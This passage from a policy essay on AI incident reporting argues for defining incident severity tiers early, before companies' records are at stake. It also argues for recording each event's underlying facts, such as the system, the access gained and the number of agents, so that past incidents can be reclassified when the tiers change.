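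It would also help to define the tiers before the figures matter commercially. Once customers and insurers use a rate to choose between companies, each definition will benefit some companies and hurt others. On AISI's figures, for example, Anthropic would look better if the standard counted incidents, and a competitor might prefer it to count actions. Companies can also change the figures by claiming less. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* acknowledges that its own proposal gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible about their systems, because those claims determine which events they must report.

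API began defining its tiers late, when the figures already affected companies' reputations. An AI committee could start before any company has a record to defend, and could include people whom agents might affect, such as software maintainers and hospital managers. It will still get some thresholds wrong. If companies report the underlying facts of each event, including the kind of system, the access gained and the number of agents and runs, analysts can reclassify old events whenever the tiers change. API's data often do not allow this.
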